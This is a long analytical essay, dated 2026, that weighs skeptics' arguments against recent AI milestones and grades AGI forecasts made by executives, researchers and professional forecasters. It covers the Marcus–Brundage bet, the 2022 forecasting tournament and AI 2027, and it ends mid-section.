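Marcus's complaints about the quality of the proof have not held up well. He objected on November 22 that it was 250,000 pages long and that, as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of Lean code to 76,000. If the page count fell in proportion, the proof would now be about 1,100 pages long. Alpöge had also described one of the ideas behind the proof as "new and shocking" in his announcement.

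Marcus's best argument is that computers can check with certainty whether each step of a mathematical proof is right, and nothing comparable exists for medicine or business. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a proof-checking program, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that volunteers had written over many years. Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he has been right.

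The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the same observation but reaches a more alarming conclusion. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. The two men disagree about how much important work a computer can check. Only part of AI research is easy to check, since code is quick to test but new training methods take longer.

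LeCun was not impressed either. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that after the proof, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said superintelligence was arriving, and LeCun mocked the idea of a superintelligence that still can't drive. Huang, by contrast, cites driving as a skill at which AI is already superhuman. Mathematics needs no knowledge of the physical world, so the proof doesn't refute LeCun's case for world models. But even if he is right about robots, AI could still meet a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work, as LEAP's does.

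His claim that LLMs can't search for answers is harder to defend. He can reply that the search came from the whole system, which makes many attempts and uses a program to reject the bad ones, and not from the LLM. Marcus (2026) makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, where he calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating that Astra writes itself a compact symbolic model of each game it plays, the kind of thing he has campaigned for. Both may be right that an LLM alone was never going to be enough, but that is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive if the companies have already started adding what was missing.

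Continual learning is the remaining gap, since Astra still forgets what it works out in each game. Even a brilliant employee would be of limited use if they forgot each project after finishing it. This gap is now the best reason to think AI lacks something essential, though nobody can say whether closing it will take one clever idea or ten years.

Some skeptics have changed their minds about particular abilities. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not be writing papers as good as the year's best by 2030. He had conceded the bet by August 2026, more than three years early, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Marcus remains skeptical, and in December 2026 he told a conference in Dubai that AGI won't arrive in 2027 because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen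 "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

Gary Marcus has been more reliable on timelines than on the flaws of particular models. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and he would have won. But most of the flaws he listed in early GPT models soon disappeared, as the writer Scott Alexander points out in a passage collected in the fan wiki entry *Gary Marcus*. Alexander once put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

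### Marcus's bet on ten tasks

When Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester reports that he called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus was right about the post, and his own standard for AGI, which comes from a bet, is unusually specific.

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms on December 30, 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They sorted the tasks by the kind of person who can do them:

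- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, plot twists and jokes included; answer questions about a new novel; write a short biography or obituary without making anything up; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The very best people:** write a Pulitzer-caliber book; write an Oscar-caliber screenplay; make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery; turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

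The first three tasks in the last group allow little or no human involvement. A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has built a system for it. A single AI doesn't have to do every task, but ten unrelated programs won't count. The bet leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because neither man wanted the outcome to depend on progress in robotics.

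Marcus stakes $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, all of it for charity. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. Shortly after the bet began, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance. Marcus and Brundage warn that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's.

The main objection is that some of the tasks go well beyond AGI. Hardly any human could do the book, the screenplay or the discovery, but Brundage can't win unless an AI does at least one of them, because the list has only seven other tasks. A reader made this point in the comments when the bet came out and congratulated Marcus on a good deal, though another thought the book and the screenplay might be feasible.

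Forrester adds that Marcus helped develop the AGI definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and then switched to the bet's harder list. Brundage could lose the bet even if an AI scored 100% on the Hendrycks definition. For an earlier bet, Marcus (2022) proposed an easier test, in which an AI had to do any three of five things to count as AGI. Following films, understanding novels and formalizing proofs would have been enough. In the new bet, Brundage would need five more tasks besides those three.

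Marcus disclosed the change in the announcement, which says that the criteria come from two of his essays, one about AGI and one about matching leading humans. Brundage agreed to the criteria. Both men call eight out of ten "strong evidence" of AGI, but they don't say that seven would be evidence against it, which matters when people cite the bet to show that AGI is far off.

Forrester's own standard has the opposite fault. Forrester says AGI is already here, in a "competent" first stage in which AI works within one domain under close supervision. That describes Astra reasonably well, but "general" is an odd word for AI that works within one domain.

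On September 3 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may soon change. Claude turned its own proof of the Riemann hypothesis into code that Lean accepts, which is very close to the last task on the list. To pass, an AI would have to do the same for 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are a good start on the video game task, although the small worlds of ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than most commercial games.

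The proof probably doesn't count as the Nobel-caliber discovery, because Alpöge was too involved.

### Clean tests and messy jobs

Even an AI with every essential ability might be further from doing real jobs than its test scores suggest. A test gives it a clear task, everything it needs and a definite right answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have long objected to headlines about AI passing the bar exam, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

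In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already an older model, 18 programming tasks from real software projects. The code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but when METR's reviewers read it, none was ready to use. It typically lacked documentation or proper tests of its own. Today's models would do better, but these things still matter to employers, and automated tests don't check for them.

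If the problem is serious, benchmark scores should rise much faster than usefulness. Some evidence fits this, such as the 133-fold gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI. Marcus expected Astra to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and he quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone work out a corporate tax return.

But AI has also become more useful. METR's later experiment and its assessment of Anthropic both suggest that AI now speeds up real work, including building frontier models. The famous proofs also count as real work, since mathematicians had wanted them for decades.

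Even a large gap between AI's performance on tests and at work would also delay AGI by only about two years if the gap stayed the same size. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would make up a 133-fold difference, or roughly seven doublings, in about 25 months. It would make up the sixfold difference between OpenAI's internal figure and Astra's reported horizon in nine months.

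This argument leads to a date in the 2040s only if the trend slows or the gap keeps widening, as Naam's data suggests it did from June to October. But five months of data from one company is weak evidence, and METR sees models improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument would apply even if the models were as good at work as they are on tests. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar path from invention to products to widespread use, with law, safety rules and habit slowing the last stage.

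This forecast is about the economy and is compatible with very capable AI arriving soon. It matters for the date of AGI mainly if the definition of AGI depends on how AI is used, as OpenAI's and LEAP's partly do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard AGI as a milestone, because they don't expect AI's effects to arrive suddenly at any level of ability.

LeCun takes the same view of jobs. Angelo (2026) quoted him in May as saying there is "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions.

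The employment figures so far are consistent with their view and show no mass unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found a similar pattern in October, with less permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations and no discernible fall in total headcount.

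These figures can't show why the effect is small. Companies may be slow to reorganize, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or the AI may not be good enough yet. Marcus told the Dubai conference that about 90% of companies investing in AI get no return, and he blames unreliable models. Ravi Kumar, the head of the consulting firm Cognizant, blames the companies, telling Fortune in January that most had not yet done the hard work of adopting AI. Cognizant estimates that existing AI could add $4.5 trillion to US labor productivity if businesses used it well, but the firm earns money by helping them do so.

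Poor returns could delay AGI if investors stop paying for new chips. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, thinks this has begun. He points out that by mid-November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had fallen 54%. Part of the fall followed Huang's departure from Nvidia, though Mowshowitz reports that President Trump soon intervened to reinstate him. Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and he admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

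AI companies have adopted AI quickly. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. The engineers there build the tool they use, need no regulator's permission and can usually undo a mistake. Recursive self-improvement would start in companies like this one, so slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would do little to delay it. Limits within AI research, such as the diminishing returns that Naam describes, could still delay it.

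## How far should executives' forecasts be trusted?

AI company executives give some of the earliest dates for AGI, and they profit when others believe them. The deadlines for several of their shorter-term forecasts have passed. Most of what they predicted happened at least in part, but often months late. One forecast, by Elon Musk, still hasn't come true.

### Amodei and 90% of the code

Amodei made the best-known of these forecasts in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it, according to the transcript (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

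The first deadline passed in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when Amodei spoke, AI was producing more than 25% of Google's new code. Six months later, Palazzolo and Drew judged in *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* that he had been wrong.

Amodei disagreed. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei qualified this, saying it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that month, estimates that AI wrote closer to 50% of the lines that engineers merged into the codebase. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

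Whether the forecast was right depends partly on what counts as code. Redwood thinks AI's share was probably closer to 90% than 50% if the count includes scripts run once and thrown away. But AI makes code so easy to produce that its share can rise without much benefit. If an engineer writes 100 lines as before and an AI adds 900 lines of little value, AI has written 90% of the code and the engineer has gained almost nothing. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, rejects line counts for this reason and marks the forecast "False in the relevant sense".

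It is also unclear when the forecast came true. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Yet Anthropic's figure for May was only "more than 80%" of merged code. If the share was just over 80%, the forecast was still unmet eight months after its outer deadline, even at a company with strong reason to use its own product.

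The forecast looks much worse if it was about all professional programmers, as most listeners probably assumed. In October, Michigan Public (2025) described an engineer, Colton Voege, who had finally tried the tools after hearing about their "incredible productivity" and found them really good at "shortcutting certain things".

The second part of the forecast came due in March 2026. It can't strictly be proved wrong, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, revisited it that month. The blogger had saved the quotation a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it, but concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly in being "too facile".

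Redwood's analyst estimated that Amodei's wording in the first missed forecast implied roughly a 65% chance that the event would happen within six months, and so a 35% chance that it wouldn't. The analyst guessed that he would have put the chance of it not happening a little over twice as high, so Amodei's error was modest for a single forecast. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei had called the forecast "absolutely true" and never clearly corrected himself.

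### Musk, Altman and Schmidt

In 2024 Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata calls the forecast "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. Chatbots could already recall more facts than any individual person before Musk spoke. But the forecast was wrong on any demanding reading of "smarter". By December 2026, nearly a year after the deadline, no single system had matched the best person at every mental task.

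Musk had qualified his earlier forecast with "probably". In 2025 he said that superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He had moved his deadline back a year, to the end of December 2026, while becoming more certain, which is a bad sign in a forecaster.

In the January 2025 blog post in which he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. By late January 2026, Cherny had not written any code by hand for more than two months, and he had submitted 49 sets of changes in two days, all written by Claude. So before 2025 ended, at least one agent was doing much of an employee's former work, though Cherny runs the team that makes it.

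The part about companies' output is harder to defend. Outside software, there was little sign of a change by the deadline, and even in October 2026 Todd saw no large effects on GDP or employment. But Altman had said only that the "first" agents might come, a claim so weak that it could hardly be proved wrong.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the boldest forecast of the four and came closest to being right. In July 2025 he thought AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By May 2026, AI's modest results on Erdős's problems were almost the only evidence for Schmidt's forecast. In September, about two months after his deadline, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

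If a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad is enough, Schmidt was right almost at once, because Google DeepMind's system reached that standard in the month he spoke. But the contest is for high school students, and a stricter judge could say that a world-class mathematician also decides which questions are worth asking, which AI hasn't shown it can do. The Navier–Stokes proof seems a fair threshold, since it would have made any human mathematician famous.

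| Forecast | Deadline | Position at the deadline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About 50% of merged code at Anthropic | More than 80% there by May 2026 |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Nearly all at Anthropic, by one employee's account | Anthropic's own figure for May was lower |
| Musk: AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not met on a demanding reading | Still not met in December 2026 |
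| Altman: first agents might join the workforce | End of 2025 | Met for some programmers | No large effect on the wider economy by October 2026 |
| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians "likely" | July 2026 | Minor results on open problems | Navier–Stokes solved in September 2026 |

### Why the scorecards disagree

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI progress and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted would take six months typically took six to 18 months. Amodei's and Schmidt's forecasts fit this pattern fairly well.

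AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades "the loudest public predictions about AI", is much harsher. By September it had settled five forecasts and counted one as a hit, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. It marked forecasts by Amodei, Musk and Altman as misses.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in scoring. The ledger records only whether the event happened by the deadline, so a forecast two months late gets the same mark as one 50 years late. Todd considers how late it was. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. jessicata correctly marks this false. But a different OpenAI model solved one nine months later, while the researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected that to take until about 2054.

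Track records also depend on which forecasts are counted. Predictions that attract attention tend to be extreme, and extreme predictions usually fail. jessicata found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who make notable short-range forecasts are more likely to expect impressive progress. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is even more skewed, because it labels every entry either "falsified" or "open" and so excludes forecasts that came true.

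More modest forecasts from the same companies have done better, and some were too cautious. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models could work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He was roughly right by METR's 50% time horizon. OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its own agents beat that forecast by more than a year.

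Todd's more favorable verdict also has a selection problem. The experts and superforecasters he compares with executives answered fixed questions on a panel, whereas executives choose what to predict and when, and someone then has to decide which of their remarks count as forecasts. Todd has a stake in the answer, since critics accused him of repeating executives' hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030.

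The period he studied also favored early forecasts. When progress is faster than almost everyone expects, whoever gives the earliest dates will look wise, whether they knew more or were simply optimistic. When progress is slow, the same habit leads to large errors. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

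It is also unclear how Todd's finding applies to longer forecasts. The delay could be a fixed amount of up to a year, or it could grow with the forecast, making the total wait up to three times as long as predicted. Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. With a fixed delay, that becomes late 2028 to late 2030. If the wait can triple, the range extends to late 2035 and includes most of the forecasts Hassabis has made since early 2025.

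### What an early date is worth

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, despite investors' fears of an AI bubble, Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports. Within hours the shares reached $114.99, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to about $95. Investors who disagree that much are mostly disagreeing about profits years away, which depend on how capable AI becomes and how soon.

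Anthropic's forecasts about self-improving AI are also statements about its business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its share sale, concludes that its core plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. The company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand before the sale. Those commitments give Anthropic a strong motive to promote AI, but they also suggest that its leaders believe what they say, because the company would be in serious trouble if they were wrong.

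Other AI companies need money too, not just Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI was also moving toward a listing.

Huang's interest is more direct, because AI companies spend much of what they raise on chips, and his September post about AGI also praised a product trained on Nvidia chips. But Nvidia doesn't need AGI to sell chips, since the useful, profitable AI he preferred to talk about in August is just as good a reason to buy them.

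OpenAI's original deal with Microsoft gave it a contractual reason to care how AGI was defined. Microsoft had rights only to pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached, so OpenAI could have cut off its largest investor from its best models by declaring AGI. The $100 billion profit test in the companies' 2023 contract limited that power, because OpenAI could not meet it by changing a definition.

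OpenAI and Microsoft weakened the link between AGI and their contract in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel agreed. Some terms, including the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, still depended on the panel's decision. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI provision. If so, Brockman's announcement in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI brought the company publicity but did not release it from its contract.

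Incentives also can't explain why executives change their minds. In January 2026 Hassabis gave a much later date than Amodei. Funding could explain that difference, since Google funds DeepMind while Anthropic depended on outside investors. But by October Hassabis had cut his forecast to two to three years, though Google was still funding DeepMind.

### What insiders know

Executives see models months before the public does. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a model stronger than any it had released, and METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models were improving faster than the public ones suggested. This early access gives executives an advantage in forecasting the next year, but it helps much less with a date five years away, which depends on models that nobody has built.

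Executives can also be wrong about the present state of their own companies. In October 2025, Amodei mistakenly told Benioff that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, and an outsider with some private contacts there got closer to the truth. Redwood advises discounting Amodei's offhand remarks and relying on formal documents, which go through more checks.

A share prospectus is the most formal of these. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement or omission in the registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Listed companies have some legal protection when a forecast turns out wrong, but it doesn't cover a first sale of shares.

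Anthropic's wording shows this effect. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research. This is much vaguer than 90%, but it still supports the general claim that AI is taking over the work of building AI, and it comes from a document in which exaggeration could be expensive.

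Legal risk distorts a prospectus, because a company is safer if it mentions every danger it can think of. Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the risk section in the quantum-computing company Quantinuum's filing has 50,400, so much of the length may be ordinary legal caution. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic played down the danger by treating the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine.

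### When warnings advertise

Company leaders also warned about AI in 2026 and asked for a slowdown, which seems an unlikely way to promote it. In a June paper on self-improving AI, Clark and Favaro urged an industrywide pause, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, Axios reported in December. Amodei has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

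Critics reply that a warning can also be an advertisement. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its share filing, and the June paper came out three days later. rentierdigital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO*, a post on a small technology blog, argues that the timing was deliberate. A company that says its AI may soon build its own successor is also telling investors that its product is powerful.

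The timing is suggestive, but Clark had published his 60% estimate a month earlier, and Amodei had been making similar claims for years. Anthropic has also given up business over its principles, which a company interested only in its share price probably wouldn't have done. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic has said the dispute could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

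The calls for a slowdown require companies to give up much less. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will invite outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. An industry-wide slowdown keeps the leading companies ahead. If one of them had held back a profitable model while its rivals carried on, that would be far better evidence of sincerity.

Even sincere forecasts may be wrong. A chief executive who wants investors to pay for AI and one who wants governments to regulate it both have reason to say it is coming soon, so a leader's fear of AI doesn't cancel out the commercial bias. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. Anthropic conceded that its productivity figures were probably too high, and in January, while his competitors were promising AGI within a few years, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near"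 it. His October forecast deserves more attention because he had been willing to say that.

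## How accurate have researchers and professional forecasters been?

Since 2022, researchers and professional forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The field's founders, by contrast, were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. His ten-year forecast for computer chess took 39 years to come true. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

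In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' dates looked much like the amateurs' and like those of older predictions that had already failed. Newer studies ask about nearer and more measurable events, so researchers can score the forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

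The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022 to forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
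|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

The experts had expected AI to reach Olympiad gold around 2030 and the superforecasters around 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Good forecasters will sometimes give a 9% chance to things that happen. Four surprises in the same direction are more worrying, though they probably had a common cause and so are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be.

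One likely cause is that the forecasters expected AI companies to spend far less. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's model assumed 34% to 91%. Even the top of the superforecasters' range and the bottom of Epoch's lead to very different amounts of computing power, because over five years spending grows 1.7-fold at 11% a year and 4.3-fold at 34%.

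The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI because they expected less change, but the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical overall. This is partly because climate technology improved more slowly than both groups expected, and the superforecasters had been less optimistic about it. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

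The typical member of each group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that simple rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were about one or the other. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The median may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

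That result doesn't make trend lines a reliable guide to AGI. A forecaster can extend a trend in benchmark scores by a year or two without understanding what drives it, but there are no past measurements of AGI to extend.

### What the LEAP panel missed

LEAP's panel has made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

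This miss is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 hard problems and 33% means five of them. A reader commenting on the results pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. Todd gives a higher score of 53%, or eight problems, for the end of 2025. With either score, AI reached the level expected for 2030 about five years early.

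The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success for the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

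The experts' 3.4 hours looks like an extension of the wrong trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's older rate. Even if horizons had kept to that rate after May 8, they would have reached almost seven hours by the end of the year. (Huxiu's figure for the newer GPT-6 Astra, 70 minutes, is much lower. Either Astra is less reliable on long tasks or the two figures come from different sets of tasks.)

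The panel was also too cautious about AI's ability to forecast. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

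Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and executives slightly overestimated it. The 2022 tournament fits this ranking, but superforecasters came closest on ForecastBench, and in spring 2026 they expected eight-hour time horizons two years earlier than the experts did.

Some of the apparent underestimation comes from checking forecasts before their deadlines. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, even in May, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Todd's October review includes several forecasts for the end of 2026, so it was bound to find underestimates first. He thinks his forecast that the leading AI companies will reach $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year may still turn out too high.

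This can't explain the results of the tournament, which was scored on questions whose deadlines had passed. It also can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath.

### A problem expected to last until 2054

The largest miss was in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, where the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one 21 months later. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000.

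Other groups expected such a solution much sooner, but still later than it came. In 2025 the median expert on LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

In mid-2026, the median forecast from 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question is stricter, since the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. The forecasters may have added some of the nine years to allow for conditions that have little to do with mathematical ability, but probably not most of them.

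Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes, and they probably apply to many other people. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, progress on benchmarks has been closer to repeated doubling, with scores going from 2% to 4%, 8% and then 16%, but he thought of them as rising in equal steps, from 2% to 4% to 6%.

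He also expected a wider gap than there turned out to be between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Skeptics who said that language models only recombine what they have read overestimated that gap even more.

### Where the forecasts were good

A survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest shows that forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In late 2024 and early 2025, they predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened.

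| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended AI research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
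| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. But the forecasters were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Enthusiasts tend to predict fast progress, which should help their accuracy in a year of rapid progress but made Simon and Minsky wrong when progress was slower than they expected.

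The FrontierMath forecast also involved some luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. The overall median was accurate because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

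Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so people had a fairly good sense of how uncertain they were. For revenue, only 58% did. The survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old, but that doesn't fully explain the low forecasts. Epoch calculates that someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

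Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd also wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". This was easier to predict than results on FrontierMath, since anyone who assumed that nothing would change would also have been right. Even so, some people got it wrong by expecting mass unemployment by 2026.

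### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes predictions with enough dates and numbers to grade. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated for each measurable prediction how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, so what it expected to take a year was taking about a year and a half.

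The overall figure hides large differences:

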